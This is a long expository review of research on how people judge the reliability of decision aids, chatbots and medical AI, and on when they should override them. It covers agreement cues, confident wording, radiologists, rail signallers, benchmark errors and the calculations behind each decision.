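Someone who is right 60% of the time will agree with a 90% reliable aid on 58% of cases (both right on 54%, both wrong on 4%) and with a 70% reliable aid on 54%. A difference of 20 points in reliability produces a difference of only 4 points in agreement. In general, the difference shrinks by a factor of 2p − 1, so agreement is most informative for the people who need the aid least:

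| Person's own accuracy | Agreement with a 90% aid | Agreement with a 70% aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 60% | 58% | 54% | 4 points |
| 75% | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| 95% | 86% | 68% | 18 points |

The person who is right 60% of the time would need roughly 1,700 cases to tell the two aids apart with 95% confidence from agreement alone, even if they knew their own accuracy exactly. They would need about 40 if they were told the correct answer after each case.

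Agreement is also a poor estimate of reliability. If this person used the 58% as their estimate, they would underestimate the better aid's reliability by 32 points. Shared mistakes raise the estimate. If a person and an aid are both right 60% of the time and make the same mistakes on the same cases, they always agree, so the person would estimate the aid's reliability at 100%.

People could do better by counting only the cases they feel sure about, as long as they are more accurate on those. In experiments by Jones and colleagues with deliberately difficult reasoning questions, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. At that error rate, the 20-point difference in accuracy between the two aids would shrink to a 2-point difference in how often each agrees with the person.

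### Agreement as a cue

People use agreement this way. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked 301 online workers to predict the outcomes of speed dates with a model's help and never told them which predictions were right. For each of the first 20 dates, most people in a pilot study had given the same answer with high confidence. That majority answer was right for 14 dates and wrong for 6.

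The model was right on 14 of the 20 dates for everyone, but it matched the majority answer on all 20 for one group, on 14 for another and on 8 for a third. Workers who had seen more agreement thought the model was more accurate, competent and reliable. They also followed it modestly more on ten further dates, where its predictions were the same for everyone.

The model that people rated lowest was arguably the most useful, because it was right on all six dates that most people got wrong. The model they rated highest repeated their mistakes. Careful workers in the high-agreement group could have noticed a problem, but only if they knew how often they were wrong when they felt sure. They were right about two thirds of the time, and a perfect model would have matched their answers only that often, so a model that matched 90% of them must have shared many of their errors.

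In a second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin showed participants the model's accuracy on the first 20 dates before they went on to the last ten. Agreement then had no detectable effect on how much participants followed the model, and they seem to have relied on the single accuracy figure instead. But agreement may be harder to override in other settings. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) varied advisors' accuracy and agreement separately, and found that agreement still influenced people who received feedback. Without feedback, people's reported trust followed agreement and not accuracy, although changes in their confidence after hearing the advice reflected both.

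In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (2022), Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues asked 493 participants to predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested. The algorithm matched their answers on nine, five or one of ten hard cases. Agreement made little difference to how much participants relied on the algorithm afterwards, but when they got no feedback, it made them more confident in their own predictions.

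The two studies may not conflict. Lu and Yin varied how often the algorithm agreed with people on cases where they felt sure, while Fogliato and colleagues varied agreement on cases where people were only 45% accurate. Agreement on those harder cases is almost no evidence of an algorithm's reliability, so Fogliato's participants were right to ignore it. They had also read that the algorithm's probabilities were well calibrated, which gave them another basis for judging it.

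Agreement within the aid's own advice can also sway people. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) split an AI's advice into parts based on different kinds of data. The AI was right 75% of the time whether the parts agreed or conflicted, but participants followed it more when the parts agreed. According to the study, the parts may come from the same model, in which case their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Similarly, a chatbot user who asks the same question twice and gets the same answer hasn't independently confirmed it.

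### Long answers and confident wording

Chatbot users often have no answer of their own to compare with the reply, so they have to judge it by how it reads. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can do this. Participants read questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered the multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered the trivia questions.

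People tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, most clearly on the multiple-choice questions, where GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time and PaLM 2 50%. They could also barely tell right answers from wrong ones. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, a participant would have given the right one the higher probability about 59 or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer 75 to 78% of the time, so they contained useful information about the models' errors that was missing from the explanations.

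In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the explanations' length and whether they began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, and a third version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, in about 9 words. Surer wording made people more confident in the answer. People were also most confident after the long version and least after the 9-word one, but the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

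Wording is a useful cue if it reflects the model's confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the cases where wording and confidence matched, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, though, probably because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much if you have no better one.

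The size of the overestimate is less certain than its direction. The researchers chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, so the models probably got more of them wrong than they would in a typical set. Someone who expected the models' usual accuracy would have overestimated it here without being misled by the prose. These models are also old, and more accurate ones leave less room for overestimation.

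An even more extreme selection of questions appears in Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because their AI almost always got these wrong. Participants could decline to answer. In the experiment that measured confidence, with 812 people, the results without money at stake were:

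| | No AI available | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% |
| Average confidence | 29.6 | 75.9 |

Paying 10 cents for each right answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one raised the share of correct answers with AI to 17%, but average confidence was still 73.5. Participants could not have known that the questions were traps, and trusting a tool that usually works is reasonable. The experiment does show that the AI's answers gave people little sign that these questions were an exception.

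### An assistant that was wrong every time

Jones and colleagues tested whether people would notice an AI assistant that was consistently wrong. For the first four of the five questions that each participant discussed, the researchers instructed the AI to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. The table gives the share of participants who adopted its answer to that last question:

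| Last question | Feedback after each question | AI right on first four | Right on two | Right on none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Participant unsure (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Participant sure and correct (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Participant sure and correct (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | – | 48% |

People relied more on the assistant with the better record when they received feedback, but the record made no detectable difference when they didn't. The first two experiments took place at different times, but the third randomly assigned 420 students to feedback or no feedback and showed the same pattern.

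In this design, participants could not use agreement to tell the two assistants apart. They had answered two of the first four questions correctly and two incorrectly, and felt sure of all four answers. The assistant that was always right agreed with their two correct answers, and the one that was always wrong agreed with their two incorrect ones, so each agreed with them half the time, as in the 50% row of the table of agreement rates. People whose confident answers are usually right might judge the assistants somewhat better.

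But the participants without feedback did resist some of the false arguments. When the assistant disagreed with them on the early questions in Experiment 2, it changed their minds 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. Yet they were no more sceptical of the assistant on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

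Their ratings afterwards also showed some awareness of the assistant's record. Asked how often it had said something incorrect, on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave an average of 3.0 to the assistant that had been right on the first four questions and 4.0 to the one that had been wrong on all four. With feedback, the averages were 3.0 and 5.6. The ratings without feedback were less consistent in Experiment 3. People found the always-wrong assistant less persuasive and more deceptive, but their estimates of how often it erred did not differ reliably.

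Even people who knew about the errors often followed the advice. In Experiment 1, participants with feedback rated the always-wrong assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them adopted its answer to the last question. The researchers calculated that about 40% would have switched by chance, because people were so unsure of their answers.

This is less contradictory than it looks. Someone who expected the assistant to be right 80% of the time, with a prior worth 10 cases, should still estimate its reliability at 57% after four errors. If their own answer was close to a guess, following the assistant would make sense. The reliability question also covered how likely participants would be to follow the assistant in a real situation, and they answered it after seeing one more outcome. In Experiment 3, when people were sure of their own answer, only 21% followed the assistant that was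 always wrong.

Feedback could make people's answers worse. In Experiment 3, the assistant was wrong on the last question regardless of its record, so participants who had learned that it was reliable were more likely to give up a correct answer (67%) than those who had learned nothing about it (38%).

In Experiment 4, where everyone got feedback, the advisor was either an AI or another participant. When people disagreed with the advisor on the first question, they switched to its answer 83% of the time if it was an AI and 50% if it was a person. After the AI had given four right answers, the rate rose only to 90%, which was not a significant increase, but after a half-right record it fell to 55%. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and is lost rather than gained. This conclusion may be too strong, because the AI's answer happened to be correct in most of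 those first disagreements. In a comparison that corrected for this, a good record raised the rate from 74% to 90%.

The AI's early advantage may also have come mostly from its messages rather than from expectations about machines. Those messages were about four times as long as the human advisors' and contained far more mathematics.

### Why people overestimate some aids and underestimate others

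Without outcome feedback, people can overestimate an aid's reliability, and one reason is that they count the errors they miss as successes. If a user accepts all of an aid's right answers but spots only a third of its errors, a 70% reliable aid will seem to be right 90% of the time, and a 90% reliable one 97%. The overestimate is largest for the worst aids. Experiments with outcome feedback often find instead that people underestimate good aids. Feedback exposes every error, and a moderate starting expectation or a short session can then leave the estimate too low.

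High expectations, like those of Kelly and colleagues' trivia workers, also last longer when no results correct them.

People who get no feedback can also underestimate an aid, as those judging ages in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* did. They could form their own opinion of each face, and the AI gave only a brief verdict, so a disagreement could easily look like the AI's mistake. A chatbot also gives reasons, which may change users' minds before they count the disagreement against it. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, a conversation persuaded people on the last question 42% of the time, compared with 17% for a message that just stated the answer. Without feedback, people's estimates may depend largely on how persuasive the aid is.

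Comparing experiments that gave feedback with experiments that didn't is also risky because the aids differ. Most of the underestimates come from simulated classifiers, and most of the overestimates from language models. Studies that varied feedback within one task provide better evidence, and they show that feedback doesn't simply make people more suspicious. In Fogliato and colleagues' low-agreement group, feedback reduced agreement with the algorithm from 76% to 66%, but their hard cases were ones on which two algorithms gave opposite answers, so feedback would have revealed many errors. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, feedback reduced reliance on the bad assistant and increased reliance on the good one.

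### Checking a chatbot's answers later

Ordinary chatbot use is usually closer to the condition without feedback. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask about things they don't know, which makes errors hard to spot. The results of financial or career advice may take years to appear, and a failed job application has many possible causes besides a badly written letter. Some historical and personal questions never get a definite answer. Lu and Yin add that a decision can itself prevent feedback, since a college that rejects an applicant on a model's advice will never see how that student would have done.

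Other answers are easy to check. A program runs or crashes, and a user can look up a quotation or a shop's opening hours. Real feedback therefore falls between the two conditions in these experiments, which gave people either an authoritative answer at once or no feedback. The experiments also had only five conversations in a single session and no payment for accuracy, so they can't show what people learn over months of partial feedback.

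Partial feedback can mislead people because they choose what to check. Suppose a chatbot is right about 90 of 100 questions, and its user checks only the ten answers that look doubtful and finds five errors. The user would estimate its reliability at 50% from the checked answers alone, or at 95% by assuming that all the unchecked answers were right. Checking 20 answers chosen at random would take more work but give an estimate within 5 points of the truth about three quarters of the time.

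## Evidence from professionals and from systems in use

In most of the experiments so far, people used an unfamiliar aid for about an hour and lost at most a small bonus if they were wrong. Professionals may use the same aid for years, and it may change during that time. They have training in the task and sometimes in the aid, they hear from colleagues whether its answers were correct, and they can harm a patient or delay a train by trusting it wrongly. Studies of professionals are therefore a useful check on laboratory results, but they usually measure behaviour or trust and seldom collect estimates of reliability.

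### Radiologists with an AI's predictions

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for hospitals. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford. For some cases, they saw predictions from CheXpert, an algorithm trained on about 224,000 X-rays to estimate the probability that each of several conditions is present. Some cases included the patient's clinical history, which CheXpert never uses. The radiologists marked their own probabilities on a slider and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

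To see how the AI changed a belief, the researchers needed the same radiologist to assess the same case with and without it. They had 33 radiologists assess 60 patients under all four combinations of AI and history, with at least two weeks between repeats so that memories would fade. Another 35 assessed 50 patients without the AI and then with it. The other 159 never saw a patient twice, so the researchers could estimate only average effects from their data.

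Most of these conditions have no definitive test. The researchers therefore took the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer, counting a condition as present if the average was above 50%.

The radiologists knew more about their aid than most laboratory participants do. They read how it had performed against radiologists in earlier research, looked at 50 example cases with its output, and had to pass a comprehension test. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought it was inaccurate.

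The AI was more accurate than 78% of the professionals. Seeing its predictions closed about 18% of the average gap between their probability estimates and the AI's, but did not bring their estimates closer to the specialists' answers on average. The predictions improved their estimates when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and worsened them when the AI's probability was in the middle of the range.

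Agarwal and colleagues described the radiologists' final beliefs with this equation:

log-odds of final belief = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds of own belief)

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely its prediction is when the condition is present than when it is absent. Someone who correctly combined two independent pieces of evidence would give each a weight of 1 (b = d = 1). The radiologists gave much less weight to the AI's evidence (estimated b = 0.26) than to their own (estimated d = 0.88). Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 30% chance that the condition is present, and the AI's prediction is four times as likely if it is. The radiologist's estimate should rise to 63%, but with these weights it rises only to 40%.

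### Why a low weight is not a low estimate

Agarwal and colleagues take no position on whether the radiologists misjudged the AI or judged it correctly but used its information badly. The weight of 0.26 is consistent with both explanations. An aid that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the condition is present, should multiply the odds by 4. Someone who gives it a weight of 0.26 multiplies them by only 1.4, which would be correct for an aid that is right 59% of the time. A radiologist who believes the AI is right 59% of the time would therefore respond to it in the same way as one who believes it is right 80% of the time but uses about a quarter of the evidence. The survey results fit the second explanation slightly better, though people can decline to call an aid inaccurate and still have a low opinion of it.

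The radiologists also made a mistake that underestimating the AI can't explain. They and the AI looked at the same X-ray, so the AI's prediction partly repeated what they had already seen. In the model that best fitted their answers, they ignored this overlap.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a shadow and puts the probability at 60%, while the AI puts it at 30%. Because 30% is well above 10%, a radiologist who ignores the overlap between the two estimates treats the AI's figure as further evidence for the condition and, with the estimated weights, raises the probability to about 67%. But the AI's 30% already reflects the shadow, so the radiologist should probably have lowered the probability.

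When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their probability estimates on average, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them. Underestimating the AI's reliability would have made them adjust their estimates too little, but not in the wrong direction.

Overlap also makes the size of b hard to interpret. A radiologist who recognised the overlap should give the AI's prediction less weight than if it were independent evidence, so some of the apparent neglect could be good judgment in another setting. When the model allowed for overlap across all the conditions, b doubled to 0.53, but the fit was worse.

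The equation may not describe how people use advice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* fitted a similar one to its participants' judgments of age, and two other rules predicted the answers better. Under one of these rules, people move part of the way towards the nearest belief that agrees with the advice, and do not move if they already agree. On average, participants who were at least 62% sure that someone was over 21 did not change their answer when the AI said the same. Under that rule, their unchanged answers are not evidence of how accurate they thought the AI was. However, the radiologists saw probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, so they may have reasoned differently.

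Some radiologists may have misjudged their own accuracy rather than the AI's. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed data from the same 227 radiologists and compared each one's average confidence without the AI with their accuracy. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence was one standard deviation closer to their accuracy gained about half a percentage point more from the AI. That difference is small, but it is about as large as the average gain. The association was weaker and not significant with another common measure of calibration, and Martin did not find clear evidence that overconfidence in particular was the problem.

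### Signallers who have used the same system for years

Some British rail signallers work alongside a system that automatically sets routes for trains and decides which late train should go first. It doesn't announce the next route, so signallers have to predict what it will do and set a route themselves if they expect a poor choice. Researchers watched 21 signallers, all with at least five years' experience with the system, for 90 minutes at a time and noted every five seconds what they were doing. Afterwards the signallers rated 19 statements about the system.

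Signallers spent between 1% and 19% of their time intervening, and people at the same workstation differed a lot even with nearly identical traffic. Those who intervened less said they better understood how the system worked and why it made its decisions. They also found it more predictable and trusted it more, but their ratings of its competence did not differ significantly from those of signallers who intervened more. The researchers concluded that understanding may matter more than reliability or competence in real safety-critical systems, contrary to most laboratory work.

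The evidence for that is thin. Reliability matters in laboratories because experimenters vary it, whereas all these signallers used the same system. They also all agreed that it performed well in normal conditions, so that rating could not distinguish those who intervened often from those who didn't. One of the reliability statements did distinguish them. The comparison involved eight people who intervened little and five who intervened a lot. Across 19 statements and three kinds of behaviour, the researchers found nine significant differences, when about three would be expected by chance.

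The ratings are more informative about what an experienced user knows. The signallers thought the system worked well on an ordinary day and badly during disruption. An overall percentage would have been of little use to them because they needed to know when to take over.

### Five years with a blood-clot detector

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed radiologists in a hospital system that introduced an AI detector of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. The first sites began using it in 2019. Radiologists rejected nearly 30% of its positive flags at first and about 12% by the second year, after which the rate roughly levelled off. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed 2 to 3% of the time throughout.

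The radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right. They may also have stopped checking carefully, or worried about their liability if they dismissed a flag and the patient had a clot. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't separate these explanations. Nobody asked the radiologists to estimate how often the flags were right, and the hospital's record of who had a clot came from the radiologists' own reports. If 30% of the flags were false, the early radiologists could have been well calibrated and the later ones too trusting. If 12% were false, the early ones could have trusted the flags too little and the later ones could have been well calibrated.

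Each radiologist also saw fewer of the AI's flags than five years of use might suggest. The AI flagged about 11% of some 63,000 scans, or roughly 6,700, an average of 36 for each of the 187 radiologists who worked in that period. Hutchinson and colleagues' students classified 40 vessels before the aid's reliability changed, and they learned the correct answer every time. By contrast, only 3.8% of the patients whose first scan involved the AI had another within 30 days, and even a second scan could be ambiguous. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not detected, the AI and the radiologist both found no clot in 54% of repeat scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or the clot may have dissolved.

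### What users say about deployed AI

Very few field studies compare users' numerical estimates of a deployed aid's accuracy with its measured accuracy. Recent surveys mostly ask for opinions. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) asked radiologists how reliable they found a tool that detects bleeding inside the skull and how burdensome its false positives were. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) asked chatbot users to rate how accurate they found the answers and how confident they were in their ability to judge accuracy, and whether they assumed answers were accurate unless proven otherwise. Like trust ratings, these responses cannot be compared with a true value. To measure estimation error, researchers would have to ask users for a percentage and then check the aid's accuracy on a sample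 of the same users' cases.

*Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* reports from interviews that doctors grew more confident in an AI tool when its output matched their own readings or radiologists' reports. Agreement with their own readings is a weak cue, which people without feedback also use. Agreement with a radiologist's report is better evidence, as long as the radiologist had not seen the AI's output first.

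Other doctors wanted figures. One had heard in a briefing that the tool's sensitivity (its hit rate) was high, and was reassured that a "normal" result was probably right. That reasoning is sound, but if few patients have an abnormal X-ray, even a poor tool's "normal" results will usually be right.

### Experience with an older version

Companies update filters and chatbots, often under the same name, so a user's record may describe a version that no longer exists. Suppose a chatbot gets 70 of 100 tasks right, and its replacement gets 18 of 20 right. A user who counts all 120 tasks equally would estimate the new version's reliability at 73%. A user who discards the old record and starts again from the moderate prior used earlier (70%, worth 10 cases) would estimate 83%. If the new version is right 90% of the time, both estimates are too low, but the first will take much longer to approach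 90%.

Discarding the old record isn't always right either, since a new version may share many of the old one's faults. A sensible user would give the old results some weight, but not full weight. This is hard to do when the user doesn't know what changed, or that anything did.

People who gave up on an aid see no new results from it, so they don't have the chance to notice an improvement that people who kept using it have. Someone who stopped asking a chatbot for calculations after a few bad answers may hold the same opinion years later. A survey that mixes former and current users could therefore find a low average estimate even if current users judge the current version accurately.

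Updates can also make detailed knowledge out of date. If a phishing filter used to miss fake invoices and now misses fake delivery notices, a user who still checks every invoice is checking the wrong messages, even if the filter's overall reliability hasn't changed.

### Benchmark scores as stated figures

A user who can't rely on old experience may turn to a published test score, but the score may come from a different system or different cases. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which AI detectors caught 88% of pulmonary embolisms and correctly cleared 86% of scans without one. About 10% of the hospital system's scans showed an embolism. At that rate, a detector with the pooled figures would flag 22% of scans, and about 42% of its flags would be correct. The hospital's detector flagged only 11% of scans, and radiologists agreed with 84% of its flags. The radiologists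 were not an independent standard, but anyone who had judged this detector by the pooled figures would probably have greatly underestimated how often its flags were correct.

Broken tasks can also make a benchmark score inaccurate. In July 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks used to compare AI systems, and estimated that about 30% of its public tasks are broken. A system that solves 80% of the working tasks would score 56% if every broken task counted as a failure and 86% if every one counted as a success. A user who takes the score as the system's reliability could therefore underestimate it by 24 points or overestimate it by 6, even if the working tasks resemble their own.

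Users can avoid both problems by checking the current version on a random sample of their own work.

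## How a wrong estimate changes the decision to override

Few users will know an aid's reliability to the nearest percentage point, and many don't need to. A user who disagrees with an aid can only follow it or override it, so a wrong estimate does harm only if it leads to the wrong choice.

### A harmful underestimate and a harmless one

Suppose every case has two possible answers that are equally likely, both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and the person's errors are unrelated to the aid's. Let r be the aid's reliability and h the person's own accuracy. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The aid alone is right with probability r(1 − h) and the person alone with probability h(1 − r), so

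chance that the aid is right in a disagreement = r(1 − h) / [r(1 − h) + h(1 − r)]

If the aid is right 90% of the time (r = 0.90) and the person is right 80% of the time (h = 0.80), the chance that the aid is right when they disagree is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. In 100 cases, they would disagree on 26, and the aid would be right about 18 of those. A person who always followed the aid would get 90 cases right, and one who always overrode it would get 80.

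If the person thinks the aid is only 75% reliable, the formula gives a 43% chance that the aid is right in a disagreement, so they override it and their accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. If they think it is 82% reliable, the formula gives 53% and they follow it, so their accuracy stays at 90% even though their estimate is 8 points too low.

The formula gives more than 50% whenever r is greater than h, so an estimation error changes the choice when it moves the person's estimate of the aid's accuracy across their estimate of their own. The size of the error makes no further difference, because the loss is the true gap between r and h. Someone who put the aid at 60% would also lose 10 points. If the aid were really 81% reliable, even someone whose estimate was far too low would lose only 1 point.

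This also casts doubt on any fixed minimum reliability for a useful aid. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites Wickens and Dixon for a critical range of 70–75%, below which people may do worse with an aid than without one. In the calculation above, the critical level is the person's own accuracy. A 72% reliable aid would help someone who is right 60% of the time, but someone who is right 80% of the time should ignore it.

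### Misjudging oneself

The person has to estimate both h and r, and can get both wrong. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026), a mathematical analysis of people judging news stories with an AI's help, derives a threshold for following the AI that depends only on the weights people give to the AI and to their own impression. The true accuracies affect only how well those choices turn out.

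Two estimation errors can therefore cancel or add. In this table the aid is still 90% reliable and the person 80% accurate:

| Estimate of the aid | Estimate of oneself | Choice in a disagreement | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 80% | Follow | 90% |
| 90% | 86% | Follow | 90% |
| 84% | 86% | Override | 80% |
| 75% | 80% | Override | 80% |
| 75% | 70% | Follow | 90% |

Two 6-point errors that are harmless separately lead to a 10-point loss together. The person in the last row is badly wrong about both accuracies but still chooses correctly. A researcher who asked only about the aid's accuracy would rank this person among the worst judges and miss the problem in the third row.

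Dzindolet and colleagues expect the case in the third row to be common, because they think people tend to overestimate their own ability. Their evidence comes mostly from other settings, such as planning, where people are too optimistic about finishing tasks.

### Confidence that varies from case to case

People are more likely to be right about some cases than others, so a sensible person overrides an aid more readily when sure of their own answer. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) derives the rule that someone whose confidence is accurate should follow the aid when their confidence is below the aid's reliability and keep their own answer when it is above.

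Under this rule, an underestimate lowers accuracy much less. Suppose a person's confidence varies evenly between 50% and 100% and matches how often they are right. With a 90% reliable aid, they should override only when they are more than 90% sure. If they think the aid is 82% reliable, they also override when they are between 82% and 90% sure, which is 16% of cases. They are right in about 86% of those cases, but would have been right in about 90% if they had followed the aid, so their overall accuracy falls by 0.6 points. An estimate of 75% lowers it by about 2 points, compared with 10 in the original example.

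In this example, the loss equals the square of the estimation error (0.15² = 0.0225), so halving the error removes three quarters of the loss. People whose confidence is only weakly related to whether they are right don't get this benefit.

### Using the wrong percentage

A person who knows an aid's overall reliability exactly can still make the wrong decision about whether to override it, because that decision depends on the predictive value of the aid's current answer, meaning how likely that answer is to be correct. The 90% reliable phishing filter in the opening example was right about only half of the emails it flagged.

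Suppose the reader is right about 80% of both fraudulent and legitimate emails. Of the 180 flagged emails, the reader would call 90 legitimate and be right about 72 of them. The filter is therefore right in only 20% of these disagreements, but a reader who used its overall reliability in the formula would calculate a 69% chance that it was right and follow it. That would add 54 mistakes per 1,000 emails, even though the reader had estimated the filter's overall reliability correctly. When the reader suspects an email that the filter did not flag, the filter is right 95% of the time, so the reader should override the filter only when it flags an email they think is legitimate.

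That advice depends on the two mistakes being equally bad. Overriding the alarms saves 72 legitimate emails but lets 18 fraudulent ones through, so a reader who thinks a missed fraud is more than four times as bad as a lost email should follow the alarms. So researchers who see someone obey an alarm that is usually wrong can't conclude that the person overestimates its reliability.

### Shared errors

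The original calculation also assumes that the person's errors are unrelated to the aid's. Suppose instead that the aid is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, and the person is wrong in all 10 of those too. They then disagree on only 10 cases, and the aid is right about all of them. Following the aid still gives 90 correct answers, and overriding it still gives 80. However much the errors overlap, an aid that is right about 10 more cases than the person must also be right in 10 more of their disagreements. Wrongly assuming that the errors are unrelated therefore doesn't change the person's choice.

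Agreement is less reassuring, though, when the person and the aid tend to make the same errors. An answer they agree on is right 97% of the time if their errors are unrelated, but only 89% of the time if their errors overlap completely. A person who doesn't realise this may skip a second opinion they need.

When people combine their own probability with an aid's, they can also make a different choice if they ignore the overlap in evidence, as Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists seem to have done. Suppose a doctor and an aid both rely on the same blood test, which raises the chance of a disease from 50% to 80%. If the doctor treats the aid's 80% as separate evidence, the odds rise from 4:1 to 16:1, and the doctor becomes 94% sure. A doctor who operates only when more than 90% sure would then operate by mistake, even knowing exactly how reliable the aid is.

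Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, worked out when the harm from this mistake, which they call correlation neglect, outweighs the benefit of an AI's advice. If little of the AI's information duplicates the person's, the person benefits from the advice despite the mistake. With moderate duplication, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse and a strong one improves them. With a lot of duplication, the person should never use the AI as an adviser, and it is better for one of them to decide alone. If the AI improves but people's use of it does not, letting the AI decide alone eventually becomes best in all three situations. The model assumes that the person ignores the duplication, so its results apply less well to people who notice some of it.

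### How far people fall short with a good aid

In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) compared people's decisions with several strategies for combining two judgments. In three experiments, 113 people decided, with help from an automated aid, whether speckled images were mostly orange or mostly blue. The instructions said the aid had been right 93% of the time in testing. After each answer, participants learned whether they had been right, so they could also work out whether the aid had been.

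People were right about 84 or 85% of the time alone and 90% with the aid. They would have been right 93% of the time if they had always followed the aid.

The researchers measured sensitivity, which is 0 for someone who is guessing and about 5 for someone who is nearly perfect. The table gives the difference between what each strategy would have achieved and what participants did achieve, across all three experiments:

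| Strategy | Difference in sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Weight both judgments by how accurate each source is | +1.00 |
| Weight both judgments equally | +0.92 |
| Shift one's own threshold by the best amount after the aid's answer | +0.69 |
| Let whoever is more accurate decide every case | +0.29 |
| Defer to the aid on a random 93% of cases | +0.11 |
| Settle each disagreement by tossing a coin | −0.27 |

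The first two strategies require an aid that reports how strong its evidence is. The aid did this in two of the experiments, but participants did no better than in the third, where it only named a colour. Awarding points for correct answers and deducting them for wrong ones made no clear difference either.

Underestimating the aid's reliability could explain part of the shortfall. Participants needed less evidence to answer "orange" after the aid had indicated "orange", as they should, but they shifted their thresholds only about half as far as was best. That shift would have been about right for an aid that was 76 to 79% reliable.

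Bartlett and McCarley doubt that participants were just bad at weighting the two sources, since equal weights would have been almost as good as ideal ones. That argument applies less well to someone who receives only the word "orange" and has to accept or reject it than to someone who averages two strengths of evidence. They are more persuasive when they point out that in detection tasks generally, people shift their thresholds too little when signals become more common or the payoffs change. If these participants did the same, they could have believed the 93% and still not acted on it fully. Nobody asked them for an estimate, so the experiments can't show whether this happened. A model in which people deferred to the aid at random, each at their own rate, fitted the data about as well as the one with shifting thresholds.

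*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated the inefficient use of aids in a more realistic setting. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley found that changing how the aid displays its advice, an obvious remedy, did not change how much people depended on it.

*Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021) reports that people came close to the ideal with an aid that was barely better than chance, and fell further short as the aid improved. This doesn't mean that they judged poor aids better, because ignoring a useless aid is already the best way to use it. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a thesis that tested aids with reliabilities of 60%, 85% and 96%, makes this point. Someone who is right 84% of the time alone would gain less than 1 percentage point by combining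 their judgment ideally with a 60% aid's, but about 14 points with a 96% aid's. A person who neglected both aids equally would therefore come close to the ideal with the 60% aid and fall far short of it with the 96% aid.

In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, 36 students sorted shapes as quickly as they could with no aid, an aid that was right half the time, or one that was right 82% of the time. Their response times suggested that even correct advice generally left their efficiency unchanged, although it helped with the difficult shapes.

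### Overrides that add more errors than they remove

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants went against the advice in 30.5% of trials. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so overriding was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Participants were right 64% of the time overall, 11 points lower than if they had always followed the advice.

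The participants overrode 39% of the AI's wrong advice and 28% of its right advice, which was better than chance. They rejected about two right answers for every wrong one, compared with three if they had overridden at random. But to break even, they would have had to override wrong advice at three times the rate of right advice.

Participants who saw the most detail about the AI's reasoning were right 67% of the time, compared with 62% for those who saw only its verdict. However, they were no better at telling good advice from bad. They accepted more of the right advice (77% compared with 68%) but also overrode less of the wrong advice (35% compared with 44%), and they were more accurate overall because the AI was usually right.

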